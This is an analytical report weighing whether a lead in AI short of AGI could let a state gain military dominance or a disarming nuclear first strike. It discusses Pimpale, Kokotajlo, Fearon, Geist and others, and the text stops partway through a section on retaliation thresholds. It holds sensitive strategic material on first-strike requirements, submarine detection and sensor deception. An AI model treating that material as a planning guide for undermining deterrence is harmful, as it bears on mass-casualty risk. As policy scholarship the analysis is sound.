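# How AI short of AGI could bring military dominance or weaken nuclear deterrence

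## Military power, nuclear deterrence and AI short of AGI

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks ranging from sorting intelligence to steering drones. This raises the question of whether a large enough lead in AI could give a state military dominance, meaning the ability to defeat or coerce any rival with losses it would accept. Much of the writing on this question concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the work people do. A narrower question is how much a state could gain from a lead before anyone builds AGI. Between the United States, Russia and China, the answer depends heavily on nuclear weapons, because a country that can still destroy its enemy's cities after losing a conventional war is very hard to coerce.

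### Two routes from AI to hard power

A state can gain military power from AI directly, by using it in weapons, intelligence services and weapons research, or indirectly, by earning money from AI in the civilian economy and outspending its rivals on arms, which need not contain AI. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, makes much the same division, treating AI's effect on force and deterrence separately from its effect on the resources behind national power.

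Their example of direct use is a thought experiment about submarines. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, a decade of work would yield a century of progress. The last of the twelve Columbia-class submarines that the US Navy plans to build would then first deploy against sensors fifty years ahead of those expected at the end of its service life. The factor of ten is an assumption, not a forecast, but the example shows why people worry more about AI speeding up military research than about any particular drone.

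The income route has the longer history. Pruet and colleagues point out that general-purpose inventions and slow shifts in economic strength have often changed the balance of power more than specific weapons did. The marine chronometer, for example, was a tool for merchant navigation before it changed naval war. Such leads usually fade as the technology spreads from the leader to others (diffusion). *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), by the American policy research organisation RAND, examines when a lead would not fade. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that economic feedback widens over time.

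RAND frames this as a lead in AGI, so the argument does not automatically apply to lesser systems. But a short summary with the same title, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, argues that competition might not even out despite the absence of an intelligence explosion (in which AI rapidly improves itself), and that winning the race to deploy AI and build its infrastructure may be enough. The underlying model includes only two blocs, with no allies or third parties, and is meant to describe dynamics, not predict them.

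Both routes depend on large organisations, which are slow to adopt new technology. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that militaries gain more often from working a technology into their training and doctrine than from inventing it. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, made a related point to Pruet and colleagues, that even abundant new technology is no use to an organisation that cannot absorb it.

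### Where "short of AGI" ends

AI short of AGI is AI that automates much skilled work but cannot replace people across nearly all of it, or sustain its own improvement without them. The upper limit of this definition is unclear because AGI is itself loosely defined. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of papers by experts who were free to choose their own definitions of AGI. Most settled on something like a system that does valuable tasks at or above human level, across a general range, with a degree of autonomy. That definition doesn't specify how wide the range must be or how much autonomy the system must have.

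People who write about the military side put the line in different places. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, works with AI that can automate "almost all low-expertise office work and most computer programming", and expects it in the mid-2030s. People remain in the loop there, running the experiments and doing whatever else the AI does comparatively badly. (Govind Pimpale is a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.)

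Another natural place to draw the line is just before AI research is automated. After that, AI progress could speed itself up, and estimates of a lead's size or duration would quickly become outdated. Daryl Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Association, 2026) quotes a July 2026 warning from leading technologists that they "could be close to automating AI research". If they are right, Pimpale's date for automated programming looks late, and the period "short of AGI" could be brief. Pimpale's scenario also relies slightly on AI beyond this line, since in it better AI helps a country build better AI.

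The distinction between AGI and weaker AI matters because arguments that AGI would bring military dominance don't carry over well to weaker AI. In Situational Awareness' *The free world must prevail*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts complete dominance for whoever leads, but his prediction is about superintelligence, with billions of automated scientists and engineers at work. We can infer little from it about a country whose AI is only very good at office work and coding. Arguments that AGI would not bring dominance apply more readily to weaker AI, because if even AGI could not break nuclear deterrence, weaker AI presumably could not either.

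### Deterrence and the parts of a nuclear force

Deterring an attack means convincing the would-be attacker that attacking will do them more harm than good. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe two ways to do this: show that the attack will probably fail, or show that its consequences will be unacceptable even if it succeeds. Nuclear deterrence rests mainly on the threat of unacceptable consequences, since no country has had a reliable way to stop a large missile attack.

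That threat works only if the weapons behind it survive. A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with devastating nuclear force after absorbing a nuclear attack. When two rivals each have this capability against the other, they are in a state of mutual assured destruction. Fujimoto and Benz recount that the United States held a clear nuclear lead over the Soviet Union through the 1940s and 1950s and tried to make it last, but that by the early 1960s most of the gap had gone and both sides had to plan around a war neither could win. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, treat second-strike capability as a central reason the two superpowers never went to total war.

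A state that wanted to escape mutual assured destruction would need a disarming first strike, an attack that destroys so much of a rival's nuclear force that the rival cannot retaliate effectively. Nuclear powers make such a strike hard by basing their weapons in several different ways.

Silos are hardened underground launch tubes. Their locations are known, but an attacker needs close to a direct hit to destroy one, and the missiles inside can be launched quickly. The missiles' survival therefore depends partly on launch on warning, which means firing in retaliation after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. This is dangerous because warning systems have produced false alarms.

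Mobile launchers are vehicles that carry and fire nuclear missiles, and they survive by moving and hiding. Russia and China have them, but the United States, Britain and France do not. In peacetime most stay in garrison, where they are about as easy to find as silos and much easier to destroy. Their main advantage comes in a crisis, when they disperse and become harder to find.

Strategists trust submarines more than any other part of a nuclear arsenal. A missile submarine is slow and would not survive long once found, so nearly all of its value depends on the enemy not knowing where it is. Submarines are also expensive to run, and most countries keep only a fraction of theirs at sea at any time. Bombers are easy to locate on their airfields, but a government can send them up as a signal and then call them back, which it cannot do with missiles.

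Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors and communications used to decide whether to fire nuclear weapons and to give the order. These systems already use AI. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, assume that it is used mainly for supporting tasks such as maintenance, training and routine monitoring, and that people keep launch authority, though secrecy makes this hard to check.

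Kristensen and Korda's chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute is also the standard public count of the world's nuclear arsenals. Their estimates for January 2026 follow.

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| All warheads, including retired ones | 5,042 | 5,420 | 620 |
| Usable stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Warheads deployed with operational forces | 1,770 | 1,796 | about 34 |
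| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 400 | 324 | 475 |
| Launchers for submarine missiles | 280 | 208 | 72 |
| Nuclear bombers | 65 | 60 | 20 |

The stockpile is the number to use for most purposes. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the warheads that a military holds and has earmarked for its forces, excluding those waiting for dismantlement. Its totals for all three countries match the yearbook's, but largely the same people produced both, so the match is not independent confirmation. Official American and Russian data have also dried up since New START, the treaty that limited the two countries' long-range forces, expired in February 2026.

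The figures in China's column are the least certain. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, believe that China stores nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers. They could reproduce the Pentagon's figure of more than 600 warheads only by assigning up to 160 to newly built silos. The count of 475 launchers includes 320 for a silo-based missile that China is still bringing into service. It excludes 300 launchers for a shorter-range missile, about a third of which have a nuclear role.

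China has far fewer warheads than the United States, although Perry World House counts it among three nuclear "peers". The roughly 970 warheads aboard American submarines outnumber China's entire arsenal. Even the 1,500 Chinese warheads that the Pentagon once projected for 2035, a figure its recent reports have dropped, would be less than half of today's American stockpile. But China can deter an attack without parity if enough of its weapons would survive one. Total warhead counts are a poor measure of that, since a force of 620 warheads that an enemy cannot find deters better than 3,000 in known places.

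### The cost-exchange ratio

Besides hiding and hardening, an attacker has to contend with cost. The cost-exchange ratio is what one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends on a weapon. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives an example with illustrative prices. If a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the ratio is 10. A country that spends $100 million on a hundred extra missiles would then force its rival to spend $1 billion on interceptors.

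The example also assumes that one interceptor reliably stops one missile. In general, the ratio is the number of interceptors needed per missile, times the price of an interceptor, divided by the price of a missile. If the defence has to fire two interceptors at each missile, the ratio rises from 10 to 20.

Either route from AI to hard power could make missile defence affordable. Using AI directly in engineering might lower the ratio of interceptor cost to missile cost. If an interceptor cost $100,000 and a missile still cost $1 million, the ratio would fall to 0.1 and the missile builder would go broke first. Income from AI would leave the ratio unchanged but let a rich enough state pay anyway. At a ratio of 10, that state would need more than ten times as much money for defence as its rival spends on new missiles.

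### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

A lot of disagreement about AI and military power comes from people picturing different prizes.

The most modest advantage AI might give a state is a better army, with sharper intelligence, cheaper drones and faster planning, which might win conventional battles it would otherwise have lost. Even this advantage is easy to overstate. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that even with full AGI, enemies would adapt, and the conditions that make decisive victory rare in wars between great powers would remain. A better army also leaves a rival's nuclear force intact. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence is a key check on the ability of even very advanced states to impose their political preferences on weaker ones.

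Nuclear primacy is the position of a state that could carry out a disarming first strike, leaving its rival unable to retaliate effectively. It is a much greater advantage than conventional military superiority, and a state could in principle have it with a mediocre army. What counts as effective retaliation depends on the losses the attacker will accept. Pimpale notes that a government willing to lose a city or two needs a less perfect strike than one that is not. Primacy also depends on the rival, so a state might have it against China, which has 620 warheads, but be far from having it against Russia, which has 4,400.

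The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 for an actor's having a level of advantage "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", as quoted in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*. Pimpale comes close to treating this as the same thing as primacy, saying that a state able to disable every other nuclear arsenal at once, without unacceptable damage to itself, would have a decisive strategic advantage.

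That seems too quick. By Pimpale's own account, the United States briefly had nuclear primacy over the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and it did not take control of the world. Perhaps it could have and chose not to. But being able to destroy a rival's weapons is different from being able to occupy and govern, or even to get reliable obedience by threats. Military dominance lies between the two. A state that wants to coerce any rival, including a nuclear-armed one, needs primacy or something close to it, and it can have that without being able to govern the world.

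### Three views, and what divides them

Some writers think dominance is attainable. Pimpale argues that cheap engineering could let the leader build, all at once, the surveillance and missile defences that have always cost too much. Kokotajlo (2019) had earlier judged that a great power thirty years ahead of the rest during the industrial era could have taken over the world. If history sped up by a factor of ten to a hundred, the lead required would shrink to between three years and about four months.

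Others hold that nuclear weapons prevent military dominance. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects that AGI would not provide a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power or a perfect defence against one. In his view, even a state with an enormous lead in wealth and conventional arms could not safely invade such a power.

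Other analysts focus more on how states' fears could lead to war or escalation than on who would win. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. A government convinced that its deterrent will soon stop working might choose preventive war, attacking now because it expects to be weaker later. Horowitz (2026) similarly argues that the less confidence states have in their second strike, the more likely they are to adopt AI in their nuclear forces in ways that speed up escalation. These arguments are compatible with either Pimpale's or Fearon's view of the engineering, and Pimpale expects rivals to build more weapons and shorten their decision times well before any of the big projects are finished.

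These positions differ on several questions, most of them at least partly empirical. Can income from AI open a lasting gap between economies, or will diffusion close it? How fast can a country turn money and cheap design work into missiles, satellites and ships? Can submarines and mobile launchers stay hidden from a rival with far better sensors? If some survive, could the attacker block or intercept the retaliation? Can the weaker side undo the damage more cheaply than the leader can inflict it? Mueller's argument adds the question of what a worried government will believe about all of this, perhaps years before anyone can check.

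## The case that a lead in AI could become military dominance

The view that dominance is attainable doesn't require anyone to invent a miracle weapon. It is a chain of fairly ordinary steps, in which a country gets ahead in AI and stays ahead long enough to build things its rivals can't answer. Nobody sets out every step in one place, but the main writers on this side supply enough for a strong version:

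1. One country opens a lead in AI.
2. The lead speeds up its military research, or makes its weapons much cheaper to design and build.
3. The country turns those gains into weapons in service, in large numbers.
4. Rivals cannot copy the weapons, or find a counter to them, in time.
5. The weapons are good enough to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent.

The conclusion holds only if all five premises are true. Even if each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of dominance would be about one in three.

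### How big a lead would be enough

One country could plausibly lead in AI. Pruet and colleagues note that AI models have tended to improve at maths, coding and writing at the same time, so whoever crosses one important threshold first will probably cross others first.

The size of the lead is much less clear. Pimpale estimates that the United States is currently seven months ahead of China, and doesn't claim to know which country will end up ahead. He suspects that AI companies stay close to one another mainly because researchers change jobs and take secrets with them. If governments treated those secrets as a matter of national security, a larger gap could open.

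*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) gives a reason to think that a seven-month lead might be enough to win a war. A soft takeoff is a gradual transition to powerful AI, with many groups improving at once. People often assumed that nobody could pull far ahead during one, because no single project would out-invent the rest of the world combined.

Kokotajlo borrowed the Elo rating from chess, where a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time, and applied it to countries at war. He claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country would have outrated the entire world of thirty years earlier by at least 400 points. His example was Germany in 1939 against the world of 1910. He also pointed out that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade.

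He then used a slogan from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that the future will be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". Dividing thirty years by that speed-up gives his required lead of 0.3 to 3 years, a range that includes seven months.

The same division shows how much the argument depends on speed. If AI short of AGI only doubled the pace of progress, the leader would need to be fifteen years ahead. Kokotajlo's examples are ships, aircraft and colonial conquest, in which no defender had nuclear weapons. Even if he is right about all of them, they provide little evidence about whether a lead could overcome a nuclear deterrent.

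He used a simple model to explain how one project could get so far ahead. Each project can use its own secret discoveries plus everything that anyone has published. The project with the largest stock of secret discoveries is then ahead of every other, even though the others together discover far more. He thought a few years of secrecy was realistic, since the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. Britain had tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but secrets leak much more easily from a whole economy than from one AI project. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in this kind of transition.

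### The mistake in the argument

A few months later Kokotajlo realised that a key part of this was wrong, and he eventually explained why in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had mixed up two measures of a lead, the stock of ideas that only the leader has and the time others would need to catch up. When everybody speeds up, others need less time to match a given stock of secret ideas.

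Suppose, for illustration, that a rival finds 100 useful ideas a year and the leader has 300 that the rival lacks. The leader is three years ahead. If the rival speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, those 300 ideas give the leader less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader now needs 3,000 ideas that the rival lacks, as many as a thirty-year lead would have taken at the old pace. The three-year lead is therefore no easier to get than the thirty-year lead was.

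Whether the leader's stock of ideas keeps up depends on how much everyone shares. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. If every project keeps all its ideas to itself, the distance between the cars grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If the leader instead gets 90% of its new ideas from public research, it's as though a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance then grows only a little, and the gap in seconds becomes much smaller.

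He still believes that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough, and that leads of that size are common today. He gave up the argument that such a lead had a reasonable chance of lasting. In the discussion under the review, he went further and said the corrected argument supported something close to the opposite conclusion when many projects share in the progress. He made an exception for very uneven progress. If 30% of the strategically relevant research happened inside one company at the start, he thought that would probably be enough.

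Christiano's position was also closer to Kokotajlo's than Kokotajlo had expected. Christiano doubted that a company could get a decisive lead, but agreed that a major power might pull ahead of others technologically and eventually win a war easily. That possibility is more relevant here than Kokotajlo's original estimate, which was about single AI projects. A government can classify research and restrict exports, and it already has an army. But it would have to keep a large share of the important ideas secret for years, and AI researchers have so far been bad at keeping secrets even for months.

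### Making weapons cheaper

Pimpale has a different argument, which doesn't depend on technology decades ahead of its time. He thinks that the systems needed for a disarming first strike rely mostly on known technology, and that countries haven't built them because they cost too much. An attacker would have to do six things at once:

- prevent the rival from launching on warning;
- find and destroy its submarines;
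- find and destroy its mobile launchers;
- destroy all of its silos;
- intercept whatever missiles survive;
- overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

Pimpale estimates that by the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. Aerospace manufacturing employs many engineers, administrators and compliance staff, and AI could do much of their work. One of his examples is the star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing. It can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand, because research and testing make up most of the price. His forecast does not depend on superintelligence or better robots, and people would still work in the factories.

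Missile defence is the most important of the projects that such savings would pay for, because some of the enemy's missiles would survive any first strike. The more of these the attacker can intercept, the less complete its first strike has to be.

Cheap engineering would also make it harder for the rival to respond. The obvious response is to build more silos, submarines and launchers, but if the leader can counter each new weapon for less than the rival paid for it, the rival's position gets worse the longer the race continues. Pimpale contrasts this with earlier arms races, which ended in treaties because both sides found them about equally expensive.

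The arithmetic is less favourable than it first appears, though. To bring the cost-exchange ratio down from 10 to 0.1, Pimpale's illustration makes interceptors a hundred times cheaper, but his forecast is a tenfold cut. That would make an interceptor cost the same as a missile and bring the ratio to 1, where the side with more money wins. So on these numbers cheap engineering isn't enough by itself, and the leader would also need the larger budget that income from AI might provide. (The longer version of his argument does speak of "orders of magnitude", which would be enough.)

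The missile's price also has to stay the same. If the rival gained the same savings, its missiles would get cheaper too, and the ratio would go back to 10.

### Willingness to strike

Unlike the rest of the list, overcoming the nuclear taboo concerns what leaders are willing to do. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale treats plausible political will as a requirement for a decisive advantage. He recalls that senior American officers argued for a preventive war early in the Cold War, when the Soviet Union could not yet retaliate effectively. President Eisenhower balked at the number of people it would kill.

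Pimpale expects better accuracy to weaken this restraint, because accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads. He thinks deaths from a first strike could fall from millions to tens of thousands. That estimate holds only if the attack goes as planned, and it covers only deaths on the other side. A leader untroubled by those deaths would still have to consider what a few surviving enemy missiles could do to cities at home.

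A government could still plausibly come to believe that it has nuclear primacy. According to Pimpale, many people in the United States thought in the 1980s that the country was close to regaining it. A secret 1983 government study found that, on generous assumptions, a new, more accurate missile might make it possible to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos.

An attacker could prepare in secret or in the open. Secrecy gives the rival no chance to respond, but a spy could ruin the plan, and the advantage is useless until the attacker starts a nuclear war. An open build-up might persuade the rival to give in without a fight, but it also gives the rival time to develop countermeasures. Military dominance, meaning the ability to coerce any rival, requires an open build-up because the rival has to know about the threat to give in to it. Pimpale also thinks missile defence on this scale would be very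 hard to hide.

### Arguments that need superintelligence

Much of the writing about dominance doesn't apply to AI short of AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" in which AI first takes over most or all of the work of AI research. According to the doctrine, even a small lead can only grow from then on. The leader uses its AI to develop new weapons and defences, and can eventually neutralise its opponents with little loss to itself. Rivals can't catch up because AI research is automated, but AI short of AGI by definition can't sustain its own improvement in this way.

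They contrast this with a "replacement doctrine", the view that AI will take over many human tasks but won't let one state prevail over the others. Pimpale's argument falls between the two. He assumes AI that takes over a lot of work, but concludes that it might let one state prevail.

Aschenbrenner's prediction also depends on superintelligence. In Situational Awareness, he argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead of 20 to 30 years over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the coalition beat it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

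Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so Aschenbrenner argues separately that a lead in AI could undermine nuclear deterrents. He says better sensors would find even the quietest submarines, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. But turning a lead of a year or two into a generation's lead in military technology takes billions of automated scientists, and building that many interceptors takes capable robots.

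Other accounts also depend on AGI or superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a decisive advantage from superintelligence that could replace the anarchy of international relations with a hierarchy. Perry World House observes that the usual examples of AI "wonder-weapons", such as a cyberattack that completely disarms an enemy, assume AGI.

Some people who expect superintelligence doubt that it would be enough for military dominance. The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the United States probably could not use a large lead in AI to undermine China's nuclear deterrent. China has its own AI industry and could use it to keep renewing its second-strike capability. Russia has almost no AI industry, so it might decline until nuclear weapons were its only source of influence.

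The post also describes how a country with overwhelming conventional forces could get around a nuclear deterrent without defeating it, by making one demand at a time, each too small to be worth a nuclear war. This might work at least partly with weaker AI, because superior conventional forces don't require superintelligence. The danger is that nobody can tell in advance which demand a rival will refuse.

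### If AI stops improving first

Amadori and several co-authors consider weaker AI more directly in AI Scenarios' *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025). Their main model assumes that AI automates the key parts of AI research. How good a country's best AI is at that research then determines every other capability that matters. They don't forecast in detail what happens if progress levels off earlier, but they warn that weaker AI might still enable disruptive new military capabilities, including some that "break mutual assured destruction".

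Their summary doesn't explain how this would happen. The warning also fits poorly with their description of the scenario, in which AI levels off before it could decide a conflict between superpowers. A weapon that ended mutual assured destruction would presumably decide one. The warning is best read as an admission that they can't rule the possibility out.

Pruet and colleagues suggest that AI could be "spiky", meaning extraordinarily good in a few narrow areas, such as cyber-security, and ordinary elsewhere. A country might then gain a large advantage in one kind of military work while its AI remained far from general.

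They also explain how a small difference in ability could have a large effect. Some plans look good for several moves and then turn out badly, as can happen when an army rearranges its supply lines. If one side's AI can reliably look ten moves ahead and the other's only six, the first side can set traps that close after eight, and the second will repeatedly fall for them. This would give the first side a better army and could win battles, but it wouldn't by itself bring dominance, because the rival would still have its missiles.

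### A century of progress in a decade

Pruet and colleagues' submarine example imagines a century of undersea sensing research done in ten years. It is the closest argument to Aschenbrenner's that doesn't mention superintelligence, and it helps explain why rivals might fail to respond in time. Submarines take decades to design, build and replace. If detection improved ten times faster than planners expected, a navy couldn't redesign its fleet quickly enough, even if it saw the problem coming. Pruet and colleagues write that existing institutions have no experience that would prepare them for such a pace.

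But slow procurement affects the leader too, because a research result can't help find submarines until somebody has built the sensors and put them in the sea.

Most of these arguments assume that AI would speed up progress by a factor of about ten. That is the low end of Kokotajlo's range, the assumption in the submarine example and roughly what Aschenbrenner means by a century of military progress in less than a decade. Pruet and colleagues also quote Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to fit 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. None of these figures is a measurement. In February 2026, Pruet and colleagues wrote that the case for AI substantially advancing science was getting stronger, but they found very few measurements of its effect and no sound way to project it forward. They also quote the researchers Kapoor and Narayanan, who worry that AI could slow science down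 by making good predictions from wrong theories.

### Whether the lead would last long enough

The weakest premise, judging by what its supporters say, is that rivals cannot copy or counter the new weapons in time. Kokotajlo withdrew his argument for this premise. Pimpale expects AI to improve over months or years, and he accepts that this makes a decisive advantage less likely, because several projects can then advance together without any getting far ahead.

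Pimpale's greatest technical doubt is about production. AI could plausibly design a cheap interceptor, but building hundreds of thousands of them depends on factory knowledge that people mostly learn on the job. He calls it "an open question" whether AI can speed this up. This doubt also weakens the claim about rivals, since production delays would give them longer to catch up.

He estimates that a country would need two to five years to get from a sufficient lead in AI to a working first-strike capability, but he doesn't say how large a lead is sufficient. Two years looks too short, because he allows three to five for missile defence alone. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that a lead of a few months is effectively meaningless in military terms, because armed forces need years to absorb AI.

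Pimpale's own figures support this. If China stayed seven months behind, its AI would be at least as good as the AI the United States had at the start for the last seventeen months of a two-year American programme, and its missiles would be getting cheaper too.

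## The case that nuclear weapons limit what a lead can win

Fearon argues that even if a lead in AI lasted and made one country far richer and better armed than the rest, that country still couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. His argument also implies that the leading country couldn't force the rival to give up anything the rival cared about deeply. The argument covers AI short of AGI too, because in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues he uses "AGI" for everything from today's language models to superintelligence.

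### Why size matters less

For most of history, an army had to beat the enemy's army before it could attack the enemy's people. Fearon, following the economist and deterrence theorist Thomas Schelling, argues that nuclear weapons removed this requirement. A country with nuclear weapons can lose every battle and still destroy the winner's cities, so the size of its army and economy no longer determines whether anyone can invade it.

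In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy gave the example of North Korea. Its population is less than half of South Korea's, 7% of the United States' and 2% of China's. He put the combined economic advantage of the United States and South Korea over the North at a thousandfold. Yet invading it would be extremely dangerous, and American pressure hasn't stopped its weapons programme. If so large an economic advantage gives them so little power over the North, growth from AI might not give them much more.

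North Korea's example doesn't isolate the effect of nuclear weapons, though. Nobody invaded the country in the five decades between the Korean War and its first nuclear test in 2006. It also has an alliance with China, and Fearon himself notes that Seoul is close enough for the North to devastate with conventional missiles. Russia may be a better example. Winter-Levy points out that the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little leverage over Russia on the issues Russia cares about most.

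Fearon compares conflict without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war or by using a few nuclear weapons. The side that cares more may outbid a stronger opponent. For example, Kim Jong Un probably cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him.

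AI could change this limit only by making a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence possible, and Fearon doubts it will do either.

### Too many steps and no rehearsal

A disarming strike has to succeed against submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time. Small chances of failure add up quickly. Suppose an attacker must destroy 100 launchers and has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If those chances are independent, its chance of destroying all 100 is only about 37%. To raise that to 90%, it would need a 99.9% chance against each launcher.

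Pimpale thinks deterrence has held because a strike on an enemy's launchers would cost too much. With more money, an attacker could buy three missiles for every launcher, so it wouldn't need to worry much about one malfunctioning. It could also buy more sensors to help find the launchers. But extra missiles are no use against a launcher that isn't where the attacker thinks it is.

The attacker also cannot find out beforehand whether the whole plan works. A government gets one attempt at a disarming strike, whereas an airline can improve a complicated system over thousands of flights. Fearon accepts that AI might improve models and simulations of the attack, but he doubts that anybody could tell whether the improved forecasts were right, because there are no real cases to check them against.

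This argument is strong, though "untestable" is a slight overstatement. A navy can test its missiles and spend years checking whether it can follow a rival's submarines in peacetime, but it can't test how the rival will behave in a crisis or whether everything will work together in a real attack.

The defender can also make the attacker's task harder. Fearon imagines a general who privately tosses a coin to choose a line of attack. No computer can predict the general's choice, because it lacks the necessary information. The crew of a mobile launcher could choose a hiding place in the same way. Fearon adds that a country worried about its missiles could build decoys or deliver weapons by other means, such as underwater drones or smuggled bombs.

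He is impatient with people who answer every obstacle by imagining a more capable AI. He concedes that he doesn't know what anyone could do if AI could brainwash a country's leaders, but he isn't sure nuclear weapons would be among the five biggest problems in that case.

Fearon's conclusion applies only to "well-postured" nuclear forces, meaning those arranged so that enough would survive an attack. It also mostly concerns whether an attacker could be confident of success, and a reckless or desperate leader might attack without that confidence. Fearon guesses that a premeditated strike is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike first.

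### Could a computer solve the search at all?

RAND researcher Edward Geist goes further than Fearon. In his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, he argues that even an extremely advanced computer couldn't be relied on to combine sensor data well enough for a disarming strike. In *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of the book, Lin (2025) sets out two separate reasons.

The first is that data can be wrong. A sensor may be faulty, or an enemy may have planted false information. The analyst needs some theory of which data to ignore, and can't get one from more data of the same doubtful quality.

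The second comes from computational complexity, the study of how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets bigger. Many different arrangements of enemy forces could produce the same sensor readings. Suppose satellites spot fifty vehicles, each of which could be a launcher or a decoy. There are about a quadrillion possible combinations, and every extra vehicle doubles the number. This matters because the computer often can't judge each vehicle separately. For example, it may have to work out whether two sightings an hour apart were of the same truck. New data can rule out some possibilities, but Geist argues that the work of processing it grows faster than computing power can, so the answer could come too late for a military planner to use.

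Lin, who admires the book, identifies two gaps in this second argument. The result concerns the worst case, and real searches might be much easier. Also, a computer that can't find the best answer in time can often find one nearly as good. Other writers object more broadly to the use of complexity theory. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, points out that the theory's results mainly describe fully general solutions as problems grow without limit. A rival's nuclear force is a specific problem of finite size. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, adds that small advantages in intelligence can have disproportionately large effects.

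Worst-case difficulty therefore doesn't rule out a good enough answer, but nuclear war makes one harder to find. The hider is trying to produce bad cases, so the search may be harder than average. An enemy can also exploit the assumptions that quick approximate methods rely on. Karadeniz (2025), in a review also titled *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes Geist's idea of "fog-of-war machines", systems that use AI to mislead the other side by feeding its sensors fake signals and images.

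"Nearly as good" may also fall well short of what an attacker needs. The United States has fourteen missile submarines, which carry about 970 warheads in total. An attacker that found thirteen of them would still miss roughly 70 warheads.

Geist's first reason, that bad data and deliberate deception are problems for any computer, seems better than his second, which depends on a theorem. The theorem shows only that nobody can guarantee a solution to every version of the search, so a particular search might still succeed. Winter-Levy says he isn't sure he would go as far as Geist.

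### What Winter-Levy and Lalwani concede

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, reach a similar conclusion to Fearon's. In the 80,000 Hours interview, they consider whether AI could help a state destroy a rival's arsenal, cut the links used to order retaliation, or intercept the missiles that survive. They expect AI to help with parts of all three, but think the defender has the advantage. The attacker must be nearly certain of success against the whole force, while the defender can often protect itself with fairly simple technology.

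Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president would have to trust the system enough to start a nuclear war. Winter-Levy adds that the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders didn't think the public would accept it.

Their confidence depends on whether the threatened country can adapt as fast as AI progress turns into a military advantage. If the advantage comes first, the country is vulnerable until it adapts. The Soviet Union faced something like this from the 1960s to the 1980s, when the US Navy was often good at tracking its submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. But Winter-Levy doesn't think the navy could ever have found all of them at once.

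They take seriously the possibility of a very fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. Lalwani says this "could really change the calculus". But that scenario involves AI beyond the sub-AGI systems considered here, so the concession matters less for this report.

A more important concession is that a country might use AI well short of AGI to get much more out of the satellite images and intercepted signals it already collects. It wouldn't need the large construction projects in Pimpale's scenario or anything else that a rival could see being built, so the rival might not know it had to respond. The country would still have to decide whether its new intelligence was complete. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, expects decisive leads in the contest between hiding and finding to be brief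 and hard to recognise while they last.

### How much retaliation is enough?

All of this depends on what counts as a successful strike, and therefore on how many cities an attacker would risk losing. Strategists have given very different answers.

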